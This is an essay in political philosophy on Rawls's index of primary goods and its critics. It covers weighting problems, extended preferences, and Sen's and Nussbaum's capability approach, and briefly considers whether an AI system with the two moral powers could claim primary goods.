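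Rawls argues from an ideal of the person to a list of primary goods, and from that list to his two principles. The argument would be circular if he defined citizens' needs by those principles. But the first moral power is a capacity to act on fair terms of cooperation in general, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out, so it doesn't presuppose his two principles. The argument does start from a moral premise, as Rawls says.

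### Who has the role, and who can refuse it

A pilot needs good eyesight. This need is objective, since a doctor can test an applicant's eyesight and the applicant can be wrong about whether it is good enough. But it gives someone who doesn't intend to fly no reason to want better eyesight. Similarly, if primary goods are what people need as free and equal citizens, a person who rejects that ideal can accept all of Rawls's derivations and still deny that the list shows who is worse off.

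The comparison with the pilot is unfair to Rawls in one way. Nobody has to fly, but nearly everyone lives under some state's laws from birth, and those laws have to assign people some role. A person who rejects the role of free and equal citizen is usually proposing another role for everyone, such as subject or believer, and his neighbours can ask why they should accept it.

Defining the role by capacities also affects who can claim primary goods. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither moral power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so an AI system could in principle have both powers without feeling anything. They imagine one whose conception of the good centres on scientific inquiry. It could use income to buy computing power, and rights would protect its work from interference. Its lack of feeling would not disqualify it, because Rawls never measured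 primary goods by the feelings they produce. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think current systems have the powers, or that future ones will unless somebody designs them to. They also expect such systems' claims to differ greatly from ours, since a system that can copy itself raises questions about votes and shares that no human citizen does. They go too far when they say that an AI system's ability to benefit from primary goods is itself evidence that it has a conception of the good, because money can benefit it in the relevant sense only if it already has one. But they are right that on Rawls's later account the claim to a share comes from the two powers. Some readers will see that as a reason to doubt the account, which also has difficulty with human beings who never develop the powers, a case Rawls largely postponed.

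Rawls's answer to people who have the powers but dislike the ideal is that they needn't accept it as the truth about human life. In 1982 he limits the list to questions of justice about a society's main institutions, and says that citizens may still think some ways of life much better than others, as long as these judgements don't affect anyone's claims to liberty and the other primary goods. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he goes further and calls the conception of the person itself "political", meaning that it draws on ideas already in a democracy's public culture and that people can support it for different reasons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give the example of a Catholic who accepts such a view because of the Second Vatican Council's teaching on religious freedom, and a follower of Kant who accepts it because they believe rational beings are autonomous.

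This is a good answer to the monk. He may believe that leaving his order would ruin his soul, and that being able to reconsider his vows is a temptation he would be better off without. He can still think that the law should let him leave, because he accepts the ideal for the purposes of the law without applying it to his religious life.

This argument works less well for the communalist, who may accept that everyone is equal in law and still find that a society arranged around individual rights and incomes erodes the way of life he values. Rawls can reply that no society has room for every way of life. He does say that it is neither possible nor desirable to enable everyone to advance their final ends, whatever these are, but his example is someone who aims to oppress others, and the communalist has no such aim.

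The argument doesn't work for someone who rejects the ideal in law as well. Kis's conservative wants censorship for the public and freedom of thought for a prudent few. Rawls could object that the public, as equals, have no reason to accept such terms. But the conservative doesn't think they are equals in the relevant respect, and no further fact about what free and equal citizens need will move him. Rawls more or less concedes this when he says that the effective use of primary goods assumes that citizens accept the ideal of the person "at least implicitly", since otherwise they would be less willing to take responsibility for their ends. If most people in a country agreed with the conservative, it would still be true that free and equal citizens need freedom of conscience, but people there couldn't use the list to settle who was worse off.

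## Weighting the list, and the idea that everyone shares one deepest preference

People who accept every heading on Rawls's list can still disagree about who is worse off. Suppose that two groups have the poorest prospects in a country. Warehouse workers can expect 36,000 dollars a year and have almost no say in how the warehouse operates. Members of small farming cooperatives can expect 24,000 dollars, but they take turns running the farm. Score the powers that go with each job from 0 to 10, and add them to income in thousands of dollars at two different rates:

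| | Income (thousands) | Powers | Index if a point of powers counts as 2,000 dollars | Index if a point counts as 4,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse workers | 36 | 2 | 40 | 44 |
| Farmers | 24 | 6 | 36 | 48 |

The farmers are worse off at the first rate and the warehouse workers at the second. The ranking reverses at 3,000 dollars a point, and a reasonable person could choose a rate above or below that. The choice matters because Rawls's difference principle requires inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, and a society can't apply it without knowing which group that is.

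Philosophers and economists call the problem of weighting primary goods against one another the index problem. As Wolff (2013) points out in *The Indexing Problem Part One*, it arises when one option offers more opportunity but less wealth, or more income but less power. It doesn't arise when one option offers at least as much of every good and more of at least one.

### How far the priority rules help

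Rawls's priority rules remove a large part of the weighting problem. No gain in income can justify giving up equal liberties or fair opportunity, so nobody has to work out how much income would make up for losing the right to vote. That leaves only powers, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect to weigh against one another.

In §15 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls narrows the problem further. Society needs weights only to identify the least advantaged and improve their position. Better-placed people often have more of everything that is unequally shared, so comparing them with the least advantaged requires no weights. A hospital director, for example, has more money and more authority than a cleaner. For the remaining cases, Rawls suggests taking the standpoint of a typical member of the least advantaged group and asking which combination of goods it would be rational for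 that person to prefer. He admits that this relies on intuitive estimates.

This advice doesn't help with the warehouse and the farm, because we have to know which group is least advantaged before we can take its standpoint. A typical farmer and a typical warehouse worker might also prefer different combinations.

Comparing people by income and wealth alone, as Rawls mostly does in his 1982 essay in Sen and Williams, avoids the weighting problem. But he concedes that this simplification presumably can't settle the choice between a democracy with widespread private property and democratic socialism, since that choice depends partly on how much powers and self-respect count. In a footnote he adds that the parties in the original position need only agree on the general form of the index and on constraints such as the priority of liberty. Later stages, such as legislation, can fill in the weights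 when more is known about the society. Deferring the weights is sensible for fine adjustments, but it leaves a good deal undecided if they help to determine the choice between two economic systems.

The priority of liberty is an extreme weighting. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, noted that Rawls defended it by supposing that everyone, once wealthy enough, would refuse to trade liberty for further economic gains. Arrow called this an empirical judgement and added that, if it were true, a utilitarian who added up people's satisfactions would also give liberty priority. Rawls's later argument from the two moral powers doesn't depend on that supposition.

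### Arrow's objection to the index

Arrow's main objection came from economists' long-standing doubts about comparing satisfaction. If a woman chooses tea over coffee, her choice shows which she prefers, but not by how much, or whether she enjoys tea more than her neighbour does. Any set of numbers that puts her options in the right order fits her choices equally well. Rawls seemed to avoid this difficulty by comparing what people have. Arrow replied that if there is more than one primary good, weighting them is in principle as hard as comparing satisfaction.

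Arrow's example is a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. If she and a healthy neighbour have the same income, they don't seem equally well off. Rawls could add health to the list, but then somebody would have to decide how much income makes up for how much ill health, and people with different aims would give different answers. If Rawls could reduce everything to one good, Arrow said, utilitarians could use that good too. Arrow conceded that Rawls needs less information than utilitarians do, because the difference principle requires only a ranking of who is worse off, whereas adding up satisfactions requires a common unit.

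Arrow is right if the index is meant to estimate satisfaction, but for Rawls choosing an index is a moral and practical matter. He grants that economists are partly right to find an index of primary goods ad hoc, because it does not belong to theory in their sense. On this view, a society can choose weights roughly as it chooses a voting age. Citizens can accept eighteen as a reasonable place to draw the line, even though no discovery about eighteen-year-olds makes it exactly right.

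Agreeing on weights is harder, because the weights people favour depend on how they want to live. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, proposes that a public standard should, as far as is reasonable, weight things as each person does. A single set of weights can't match those of both a farmer who accepted lower pay to have a say in her work and a warehouse worker who would never make that trade.

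### Conflicts with what people prefer

Using income alone removes the need for weights but creates another problem. Rawls says in a footnote that the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed, in his 1979 article *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, that the difference principle applied to income is incompatible with the Pareto principle. Under the Pareto principle, one arrangement is better than another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

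Suppose that under one labour law the lowest-paid workers earn 22,000 dollars a year for working fifty hours a week, and under another they earn 20,000 dollars a year for working thirty-eight. Everyone in the country, including the lowest-paid, prefers the second law. The Pareto principle therefore favours the second law, but the difference principle favours the first, because the lowest income is higher under it.

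Rawls didn't think this conflict with the Pareto principle was serious, because the principle has only a subordinate place in his theory and he had other reasons for comparing people by primary goods. His answer is consistent, but it would be hard to explain to the lowest-paid workers why they should work longer hours for their own benefit when they would rather have the time. Adding leisure to the list would solve this case, but would require weighing leisure against income.

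Gibbard proposed a version of the difference principle without an index. It uses a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of prospects and leaves others unranked. The simplest partial ordering would count one person as better off than another only if she has more of everything. But as Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, notes, even this modest rule conflicts with the Pareto principle. The trouble arises once people's own preferences settle which of two positions is better for them. Suppose that Ann cares mostly about income and Ben mostly about powers:

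1. Ann with 21,000 dollars and 8 points of powers is better off than Ben with 20,000 dollars and 7 points, because she has more of both.
2. Ben is better off with 20,000 dollars and 7 points than with 31,000 dollars and 3 points, because he prefers it.
3. Ben with 31,000 dollars and 3 points is better off than Ann with 30,000 dollars and 2 points, because he has more of both.
4. Ann is better off with 30,000 dollars and 2 points than with 21,000 dollars and 8 points, because she prefers it.

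Together these steps imply that Ann in her first position is better off than she is in that same position, which is absurd. Rawls would reject steps 2 and 4, since he doesn't compare people by their preferences. Anyone who keeps those steps has to limit the rule about having more of everything. Fleurbaey argues that a fairness-based approach to social choice can save part of that rule.

### Moving the differences into the choice

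These conflicts arise because people want different things. In *Justice et équité* (1972), the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm argued that everyone has the same preferences at the deepest level. If two people seem to have different preferences, something must cause the difference, and Kolm includes that cause in the description of the options. For example, Tom likes hot curry because he grew up eating it, and Inès dislikes it because she didn't. Kolm would ask them to rank "curry for someone who grew up with it" and "soup for someone who didn't", rather than just curry and soup. If the options include every cause of difference, he thinks, everyone must rank them alike. He calls the shared ranking a fundamental preference and, when it covers all human beings, identifies it with human nature.

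Rawls discusses this proposal in the later sections of his essay in Sen and Williams. Following Kolm, he notes two ways to find preferences that everyone shares. The list of primary goods narrows the options to a few things that everyone is presumed to want more of. Kolm instead widens the options until they include the people themselves.

Arrow had given the second idea a mathematical form in 1977:

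w = u(x, y)

Here x stands for a person's circumstances, including property, rights and opportunities, and y stands for the traits and ends that affect how well those circumstances suit the person, such as abilities, tastes and aims. The function u combines x and y into a level of well-being, w. The function is the same for everyone, but people reach different levels because their x and y differ. Only the order of the levels matters, so 54 means more well-being than 38, but the size of the gap has no meaning.

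For example, suppose u is a person's income in thousands of dollars, plus their powers multiplied by how much they care about powers. Dana, who works in the warehouse, hardly cares about powers, so her multiplier is 1. Eli, at the cooperative, cares a great deal about them, so his is 5.

- Dana: 36 + (1 × 2) = 38
- Eli: 24 + (5 × 6) = 54

Eli is better off. Nobody had to choose a public weight for powers, because each person's own weight is part of y. But everyone has to accept this ranking, so Dana must agree that it would be better to be in Eli's whole situation, with his aims as well as his farm.

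### Rawls on "bare persons"

Dana could also raise her level without changing jobs. If she came to care about powers as much as Eli does, her score would be 36 + (5 × 2), or 46. Rawls points out that people who shared this preference would be willing to adjust their aims in this way. He calls them "bare persons", people ready to drop any conviction or loyalty if they expect this to raise their place in the public ranking.

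He contrasts them with the citizens of a society in which one group values gentleness and the contemplation of nature, while the other enjoys risk and competition. Each group dislikes the other's way of life and judges lives by its own aims, so they share no ranking of whole lives. Arrow had a similar worry about his own formula. He wrote that reducing a person to a list of qualities denies "his individuality in a deep sense", though he wasn't sure he could defend the thought.

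A defender of the formula might reply that people can agree on who is better off without wanting to change places. A fan of a struggling football club may admit that the champions' fans have more fun and still not want to become one of them. This reply works if w measures enjoyment. But the fan doesn't prefer the life with more enjoyment, so the formula would no longer represent a preference that everyone shares. Relatedly, Rawls says that the idea of a bare person is psychologically intelligible only to someone who accepts a hedonist account of the good.

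### Causes and objects of preference

In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) argues that Kolm's method rests on a mistake. In one example, a person cares more about comfort and less about excitement as she ages. A formula can describe her preferences at every age, and the number it gives may rise as she gets older. That doesn't mean she likes getting older, because another formula can describe the same preferences with a number that falls. Age is a cause of her preferences, and the formula contains no information about whether she prefers one age to another.

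The calculation for Dana and Eli has the same flaw if it rests only on what each of them prefers. Dividing each person's total by that person's multiplier leaves each person's own ranking of jobs unchanged, but it makes Dana's score 38 and Eli's 10.8. Dana is now ahead, whereas the first formula put Eli ahead, and both formulas fit their preferences about jobs equally well.

The economist John Harsanyi developed the idea of a shared ranking before Kolm. He asked people to rank whole lives, including the tastes of the person living them. These rankings are called extended preferences. Harsanyi thought a person could form them by imagining being in someone else's position with that person's tastes, education and values. He expected everyone's extended preferences to agree because the same psychological laws govern how everyone's preferences arise.

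Broome replies that the same laws produce different preferences in people with different histories. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite. He knows he wouldn't value knowledge in the same way if he were an adviser, but he values it now, and thinking about what caused his values doesn't stop him from holding them.

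Broome finds a second argument in Harsanyi and Arrow. If I took on all of Eli's characteristics, nothing of me would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for me as it is for Eli. The same is true for anyone else who imagines being Eli. So if people prefer what would be better for them, everyone should rank Eli's life in the same place. Broome accepts all of this except the assumption that people's extended preferences follow what is better. My preferring Eli's life to Dana's can't make Eli better off than Dana. He also sees no irrationality or ignorance in his disagreement with the financial adviser. He thinks people can compare well-being, but doubts that these comparisons can be based on preferences.

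### Keeping extended preferences without agreement

Later defenders have mostly given up the claim that everyone agrees. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, also gives up Harsanyi's method of imagining oneself in another person's place. Adler argues that a woman born in 1980 can't coherently prefer to have been Cleopatra if being born around 1980 is essential to who she is. A preference between lives might also reflect something other than well-being. For example, a strictly impartial person might not mind whether she had the lowest or the highest income in a society, although the person with the lowest is normally worse off.

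Adler replaces empathy with sympathy. A spectator compares two possible lives for Cleopatra by caring only about her and asking which life he would prefer her to have. The spectator can't care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time, so he compares them by judging directly which is better off. Adler then pools the views of many spectators, counting one person as at least as well off as another only if every spectator thinks so.

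This avoids Broome's objection, since it doesn't require a single shared preference. But Adler's comparisons between people come from judgements about well-being, which Harsanyi had hoped to derive from preferences. Adler denies that this is viciously circular. He compares it to defining red things as those that look red to normal observers, where people's perceptions help settle the facts. The comparison is less convincing for whole lives, because observers agree about the colour of a tomato far more often than about whether an academic is better off than a financial adviser.

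Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think Adler worries too much about the Cleopatra example. They argue that "John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus" makes sense even though John could never be either. They object instead that people's extended preferences differ, and that every way of dealing with the differences has a serious problem. If other people's preferences can override Dana's about her own life, then her good no longer depends on what she prefers. If a theory ranks two people only when everyone agrees, it leaves most pairs unranked. Even in a population the size of a medium-sized country, one person who rationally regards education as bad is enough to block the judgement that a more educated person is better off than someone otherwise the same.

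A theorist could instead define rational people so that they always agree. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with true beliefs about arithmetic.

Adler acknowledges that his pooling rule may leave too many pairs unranked. He also suggests that some gaps may be acceptable, because if facts about well-being depend on agreement among well-informed spectators, there may be no fact where they disagree. That is reasonable for Cleopatra and Shakespeare. But if spectators disagree about Dana and Eli, a government applying the difference principle still has to decide whether to help the warehouse workers or the farmers first.

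## The argument from what goods enable people to do

Even if the warehouse workers and the farmers agreed on how many dollars a point of powers is worth, one person could be worse off than another with the same score. Suppose one warehouse worker walks to his shift and another, who earns the same wage but can't walk, spends a quarter of it on taxis. Rawls's index gives them the same score. In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford, Sen (1979) argued that any list of goods misses part of how well off people are, because people differ in what they can do with the same goods.

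Sen's first examples of capabilities, or real opportunities, are being able to move about, meet one's nutritional needs, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the social life of one's community. What people can do with the same goods depends on their health, climate, location, working conditions and body size. Even if both are healthy, a roofer in a cold town needs more food and thicker clothes than a clerk in a warm one, so the same wage leaves him with less to spare.

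Sen separates capabilities from "functionings", which are what a person actually does or is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates the difference with two equally undernourished men, one who is fasting but could eat and one who has no food. Wells (2013), in *Reasoning about Development*, applies the distinction to Gandhi's fast of 1932. Gandhi's weight alone would not have shown that he was going hungry by choice, for a political cause.

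### A contented man who can't walk

Sen's main case is a man with a physical disability. Suppose that Omar, who can't walk, and Beth, who can, have 50,000 dollars a year to divide between them. Omar's satisfaction is the square root of his income in thousands of dollars, and Beth's is twice the square root of hers. As in Sen's example, Omar gets half as much satisfaction as Beth from any given income. For both of them, each extra thousand dollars adds less satisfaction than the one before.

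A utilitarian, who wants the largest total satisfaction, gives Omar only 10,000 dollars because Beth turns money into satisfaction more efficiently. Someone who wants the two to be equally satisfied gives Omar 40,000. Rawls's difference principle gives each of them 25,000 if income is the only good and the sum to divide is fixed.

Now suppose Omar has a cheerful temperament, which adds 5 units to his satisfaction whatever his income. With incomes of 25,000 dollars each, he and Beth both have 10 units.

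| Aim | Omar's share if his disability makes him unhappy | Omar's share if he is contented |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total satisfaction | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Equal satisfaction | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| Equal primary goods | 25,000 | 25,000 |

Omar is contented but can't climb stairs, and none of the three aims would justify giving him more money than Beth for a wheelchair. Combining the aims doesn't help, because his inability to move about makes no difference under any of them. Sen says that if we still think Omar has a claim to the wheelchair, that claim must rest on something else, and he suggests basic capabilities.

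Many disabled people would gain more satisfaction from extra money than other people would, so a utilitarian would favour them. Sen argues that Omar's claim shouldn't depend on whether he would gain more.

Sen accuses Rawls of "fetishism", meaning that he treats goods as if they were themselves a person's advantage, when advantage is a relation between a person and goods. Utilitarians avoid this mistake about income because they value it for the happiness it produces, but Sen thinks they make a different one by looking only at people's mental reactions. He adds that Rawls explains why primary goods matter by referring to what people can do with them, but still measures the goods instead of what people can do.

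The charge is fairest for income, because money is less close to being an opportunity to do something than freedom of conscience is. Listing the social bases of self-respect, rather than self-respect itself, at least keeps the measure open to public inspection. Sen has to show that the information Rawls leaves out is worth the trouble of collecting, as it plainly is for someone in Omar's position.

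### Wants that shrink to fit

Sen suggests that a disabled man might be content because he is jolly by nature, expects little from life, looks forward to a reward after death, or thinks he is being justly punished for misdeeds in an earlier life. The second reason, that he expects little, has had the most influence on later writers. In a 1985 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen describes beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives who come to terms with their situation because they have to get through it.

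The philosopher Jon Elster calls wants of this kind adaptive preferences. His essay "Sour Grapes", in Sen and Williams, takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If we judge the fox's loss by his wants, he loses nothing when someone puts the grapes out of reach. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

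Some people, unlike the fox, change their preferences because they have learned something. A farm labourer who moves to a city may come to like it because he has learned what city life is like. Elster's test is to ask what would happen if he moved back. If he has learned about both places, he should still prefer the city, but if he has merely adapted, he will soon prefer the countryside again.

Elster also distinguishes adaptation from the deliberate shaping of one's own wants. Adaptation happens without a person noticing, usually by thinking less of what he can't have. People who change their wants on purpose tend to find more to like in what they can have. Rawls needs this distinction because he expects citizens to fit their aims to a fair share of goods. A music lover who can't afford concerts and joins a choir is doing what Rawls asks. If she instead persuades herself that music was never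 worth hearing, her wants fit her income equally well, but it would be odd to say she had taken responsibility for her ends.

Adaptive preferences count against a simple desire theory because someone who merely stops hoping for more has fewer unsatisfied wants, and so counts as better off. They can also make a real improvement look like a loss. Elster's example is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose that villagers had 60 units of satisfaction with the wants they had in the village, but only 50 in the town, where they learned to want more than they could get, and that once in the town they would refuse to go back. A utilitarian who compares the totals must say that they should have stayed. Elster finds this unacceptable, because people who have stopped limiting their wants to fit their circumstances have gained something, even if they are more frustrated. He admits that some of the frustration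 might have come from unrealistic hopes, which would weaken the example.

A desire theorist can reply that only desires formed in good conditions should count, but then someone has to say which conditions are good enough. Elster admits that he can't define an autonomous want, but he offers a partial test. If a person wants to do something and knows that he is free not to do it, then necessity did not produce the want. To apply this test to a housewife who says that she wants to stay at home, we have to know whether she could get a job, which is a question about her capabilities.

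Under Sen's argument, Omar can be as happy as he says he is and still have a claim to a wheelchair. Adaptive preferences don't show that contented people are mistaken. Omar may have thought hard about his life and built it around chess and his grandchildren, and an economist would insult him by calling his happiness a symptom of adaptation.

Primary goods are still partly subject to the problem. Elster points out in a footnote that when one person has more of one good but less of another than someone else does, Rawls needs preferences to compare their shares. If a typical farm worker says that powers matter little to her, she may be saying so because she never expected to have any.

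### Rawls's replies

In his early defence, Rawls postponed the problem. He wrote in 1975 that hard cases can distract us by making us think of people whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen answered that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake.

In a footnote to his 1982 essay in Sen and Williams, Rawls conceded that for special medical needs, an index of basic capabilities may "serve as an essential complement to the use of primary goods". He hoped that legislators could provide for the ordinary illnesses of working citizens, and then perhaps extend their solution to harder cases. If they couldn't provide for even the ordinary illnesses, he wrote, the idea of primary goods might have to be abandoned.

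Rawls replies most fully in §51 of *Justice as Fairness* (2001). He says that he does take capabilities into account, because he chose the goods on the list by asking what people with the two moral powers need as citizens. This is true and explains why income is on the list, but it doesn't answer Sen's objection that two people with the same income can be unequally able to do what citizens do.

Rawls then argues that the index is more flexible than Sen supposes. Differences in ability above the minimum that a cooperating citizen needs don't call for different shares of goods. For example, some people have a better temperament for being a judge. A just society gives everyone an education and a fair chance at the job, then lets the better candidates get it, without needing to measure anyone's capabilities to distribute goods.

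He treats illness and accidents differently, because they can push a citizen below that minimum for a time. To handle them, he relies on three features of the index. Legislators can fill in its details once they know how common various illnesses are and what treatment costs. Income and wealth can include services that the government provides, such as health care. And the index measures what people can expect over a whole life, not what they receive in a given year. Suppose that every citizen can expect care worth 5,000 dollars a year on average. This year one needs a 60-dollar prescription and another needs a 90,000-dollar operation. Their shares were still equal, because they had the same expectation before either fell ill.

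Rawls says legislators should extend this health cover until further spending would lower the overall expectations of the least advantaged, who also need schools, pensions and a productive economy. Within the health budget, treatment that lets people resume their lives as cooperating members of society is very urgent, while cosmetic medicine does not seem to be a need at all.

This is a good account of health insurance, and it shows that Sen was wrong if he thought a list of goods must give everyone the same treatment. But Rawls gets this flexibility by using the information that Sen wanted. To see that the operation is more urgent than a facelift, legislators have to ask what each would enable the patient to do, since they can't tell from the price.

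Omar also fits awkwardly into the scheme. His disability is permanent, so he hasn't fallen below the minimum "for a time", yet with a wheelchair and some ramps he can work and vote like anyone else. Legislators could sensibly cover his wheelchair along with other people's operations. Rawls sets aside people whose disabilities are so grave that they can never contribute to social cooperation. He says in a footnote that we obviously have duties to them, but that he doesn't know how far his theory can cover them. If Sen has a plausible view of these cases, he says, it might be possible to add it.

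### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Sen's lecture gives examples of capabilities but no list. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who worked with him at a research institute in Helsinki from 1987 to 1989, has supplied one. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) and later books, she names ten central capabilities:

1. Life: being able to live a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health, including nourishment and shelter.
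3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from assault, and having choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought, developed by education and protected by freedom of expression.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and form attachments without overwhelming fear.
6. Practical reason: being able to form a conception of the good and plan one's own life.
7. Affiliation: being able to live with and care about others, and having the social bases of self-respect.
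8. Other species: being able to live with concern for animals, plants and the natural world.
9. Play: being able to laugh and enjoy recreation.
10. Control over one's environment, through political participation and through property and work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum wants constitutions to guarantee each of these to everyone up to a threshold. The guarantee covers the capability rather than its use, so a monk who fasts and never plays games has lost nothing the state owed him. She also holds that a large amount of one capability can't make up for a shortfall in another, so she doesn't need to combine them into a single index. But a poor country that can't afford both hospitals and schools still has to decide which to build first.

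Some items on the list are close to Rawls's ideas. Practical reason is nearly the same as his second moral power, and the seventh item borrows his phrase "the social bases of self-respect". Health, emotions, play and relations with other species go well beyond anything he included.

Nussbaum first defended such a list by drawing on Aristotle. In essays from around 1990, she asked which activities are so central that we would hesitate to call a life without them human. She looked for answers in the stories that people in many cultures tell about gods and monsters, which show where the tellers draw the boundaries of a human life. She meant this as an inquiry into what people, on reflection, value in being human, not as biology.

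This test supports some items much better than others. A being that never formed attachments or planned anything would seem alien to most of us, but plenty of people live in cities and take no interest in animals or plants, and we still recognise them as human. Cruelty is as common in the world's stories as play, so whoever draws up the list must already be selecting the good parts of human life. The test also has the ugly implication that people with profound cognitive disabilities, who are certainly human, might not count as human because they may lack several of the items.

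By 2000 Nussbaum was defending the list differently, using Rawls's *Political Liberalism* as her model. She now presents it as part of a political agreement that people with different religions and philosophies could each support for their own reasons. A Muslim, a Christian and an atheist might all accept that every woman should be able to go to school, without agreeing about why human beings matter. The list still expresses a moral idea, human dignity, but people can endorse it without accepting Aristotle's account of human life.

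The new defence makes the list easier to accept in a divided society, but the list now depends on an agreement that Nussbaum predicts but can't show exists. If a traditionalist rejects women's control over reproduction, Nussbaum can reply that reasonable people will come to accept it, but that reply depends heavily on who counts as reasonable. Rawls has the same problem with people who reject the ideal of free and equal citizens.

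### Why Sen won't fix a list

Sen has declined to endorse Nussbaum's list or to write a definitive one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks that a philosopher who settles the list in advance ignores both the values that people may come to have and the role of democracy. In his view, philosophers can propose and defend items, but the people concerned should choose through public discussion and democratic procedures.

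He doesn't expect them to agree on every weight, and thinks they often won't need to. Suppose four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. All four must agree that two units of health and one of literacy are better than one of health and two of literacy. The scores are 2.5 and 2 on the first person's weights, and 2.2 and 1.4 on the fourth person's. But they would disagree about whether to give up one unit of health for three of literacy. The exchange would be worth a gain of half a unit of health to the first person and a loss of two-fifths of a unit to the fourth.

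This method gives results only while the weights stay within a narrow range. If a fifth person values literacy twice as much as health, the agreement about the first pair disappears, much as a single dissenter can block Adler's comparisons between lives. Sen's hopes are more realistic for what he calls basic capabilities, such as nutrition, shelter, health and education up to a minimum, because people who disagree about much else can usually agree that someone who lacks these is badly off.

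Some critics call Sen's approach illiberal because he isn't neutral about what makes a life go well, while others complain that he leaves too much unsaid. A longer list would answer the second complaint but make the first worse. Wells thinks that critics often misread Sen by expecting a complete theory from him, when many of his concepts are there to show what other theories leave out. On that reading, the 1979 lecture succeeds without a list. Sen says at the end that his case against utility and primary goods would stand even if readers rejected basic capabilities as the replacement.

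### Cohen and Arneson on what to equalise

Sen's lecture started a long argument among egalitarian philosophers about what people should be more equal in. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argues that egalitarians should care most about whether people's fates result from choice or luck. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) compares two people who need twice the usual income to reach an ordinary level of well-being. One shops at Fortnum & Mason, an expensive London grocer, because he can't be bothered to walk to the market. The other needs kidney dialysis. Cohen thinks it would be unfair to make others pay for the shopper's laziness, but he thinks the patient has a claim to help because her condition is bad luck.

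Richard Arneson, an American philosopher, reached a similar view in an article published the same year. He proposed that people should have equal opportunity for welfare, and he defined welfare as the satisfaction of considered preferences. On this view, if two people start with equally good prospects and make different choices, it is not unjust for one to end up more satisfied than the other. Arneson could therefore oppose subsidizing someone who deliberately cultivated a taste for rare wine, but support helping someone who has an expensive taste through no fault of their own.

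That is a problem for Rawls, who would help neither of them. Cohen adds that Rawls is inconsistent in holding people responsible for their tastes. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls doubts that people deserve to be rewarded for effort, because their willingness to try depends so much on their abilities and upbringing. The same could be said of a taste for wine, which gives Rawls another reason to rely on fairness to other citizens and drop the point about self-discipline.

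Arneson objects to Sen's approach because people don't care about most of their capabilities. A man who will never want to trek to the South Pole doesn't care whether he could. Somebody therefore has to pick out the capabilities that matter, and Arneson sees two ways to do it. We could use the person's own considered preferences, but that amounts to measuring opportunity for welfare. Any other standard would involve telling people what is good for them, and Arneson doubts that anyone could justify one.

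This dilemma is serious for a full ranking of capabilities, but Sen can avoid it for a short list of basic ones. Being able to leave the house is useful for so many purposes that Omar can have a claim to it without wanting any particular one of them. Sen is then defending basic capabilities on much the same grounds that Rawls first gave for primary goods, which is that they help with almost any plan of life.

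Cohen argues that neither welfare nor capability is enough by itself. Most egalitarians would give a paralysed man a wheelchair before asking whether he was unhappy, which counts against Arneson. But Cohen then imagines that the man can move his arms well but suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. Egalitarians would want to give him the medicine too, and their reason can't be that he is unable to move his arms. Cohen concludes that people should have equal access to "advantage", which includes welfare but is wider. He admits that the proposal is rough. It covers both the wheelchair and the medicine, but he has no method for weighing pain against immobility.

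Cohen (1990), in *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities*, also objects to the word "capability". A baby benefits from milk without exercising any ability to feed itself, and a village benefits when a health department clears the malarial mosquitoes, even if the villagers had no part in it. Sen regards freedom from malaria as a real freedom because people have reason to want a life without the disease, even though removing it doesn't increase the number of options they have. Wells sees the dispute as partly verbal, but Cohen is right that some of the most important things goods do for people don't depend on anyone's choosing. A list that mentioned only opportunities would be a poor guide to caring for infants or people with advanced dementia.

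### What a capability list makes more objective

Some capabilities are easy to check. A physiotherapist can test whether Omar can climb a flight of stairs, and her report is as good a public record as his tax return. It is much harder to find out whether a woman who has never voted could have done so. She may have no interest in politics, or her husband may have threatened her, and voting records would be the same in both cases. To measure a capability, we have to know what would have happened if the person had chosen differently, which we can often only guess.

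One reason Rawls gives for staying with goods is that a scientific measure of the full range of people's capabilities is impossible in practice. He allows that a society could add people's developed abilities, or physical pain, to the index if necessary, but he thinks it much better not to, so that the measure stays objective and uses information people can easily get and understand. This is persuasive as an argument about tax law, but it would be a bad reason for ignoring a disability that any doctor could confirm.

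A capability list describes a person's position more accurately than a list of goods does. It corrects the mistake of treating Omar and Beth as equals because they have the same income, and this correction doesn't depend on how either of them feels. But it doesn't settle which capabilities belong on the list or how much each should count. In his lecture, Sen calls the indexing of capabilities a serious problem, comparable to the one Rawls faces, and expects the weights to depend on the society's culture. The teacher and the friar could agree about everything each of them is able to do and still disagree about whether being able to earn a salary makes anyone better placed.

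The disagreement therefore shifts to which capabilities belong on the list and how to weigh them, and it shrinks when people lack basic ones. Citizens who couldn't agree on whether to include play, or on how to weigh literacy against health, could still agree that Omar should be able to leave his house, and buy him the wheelchair.

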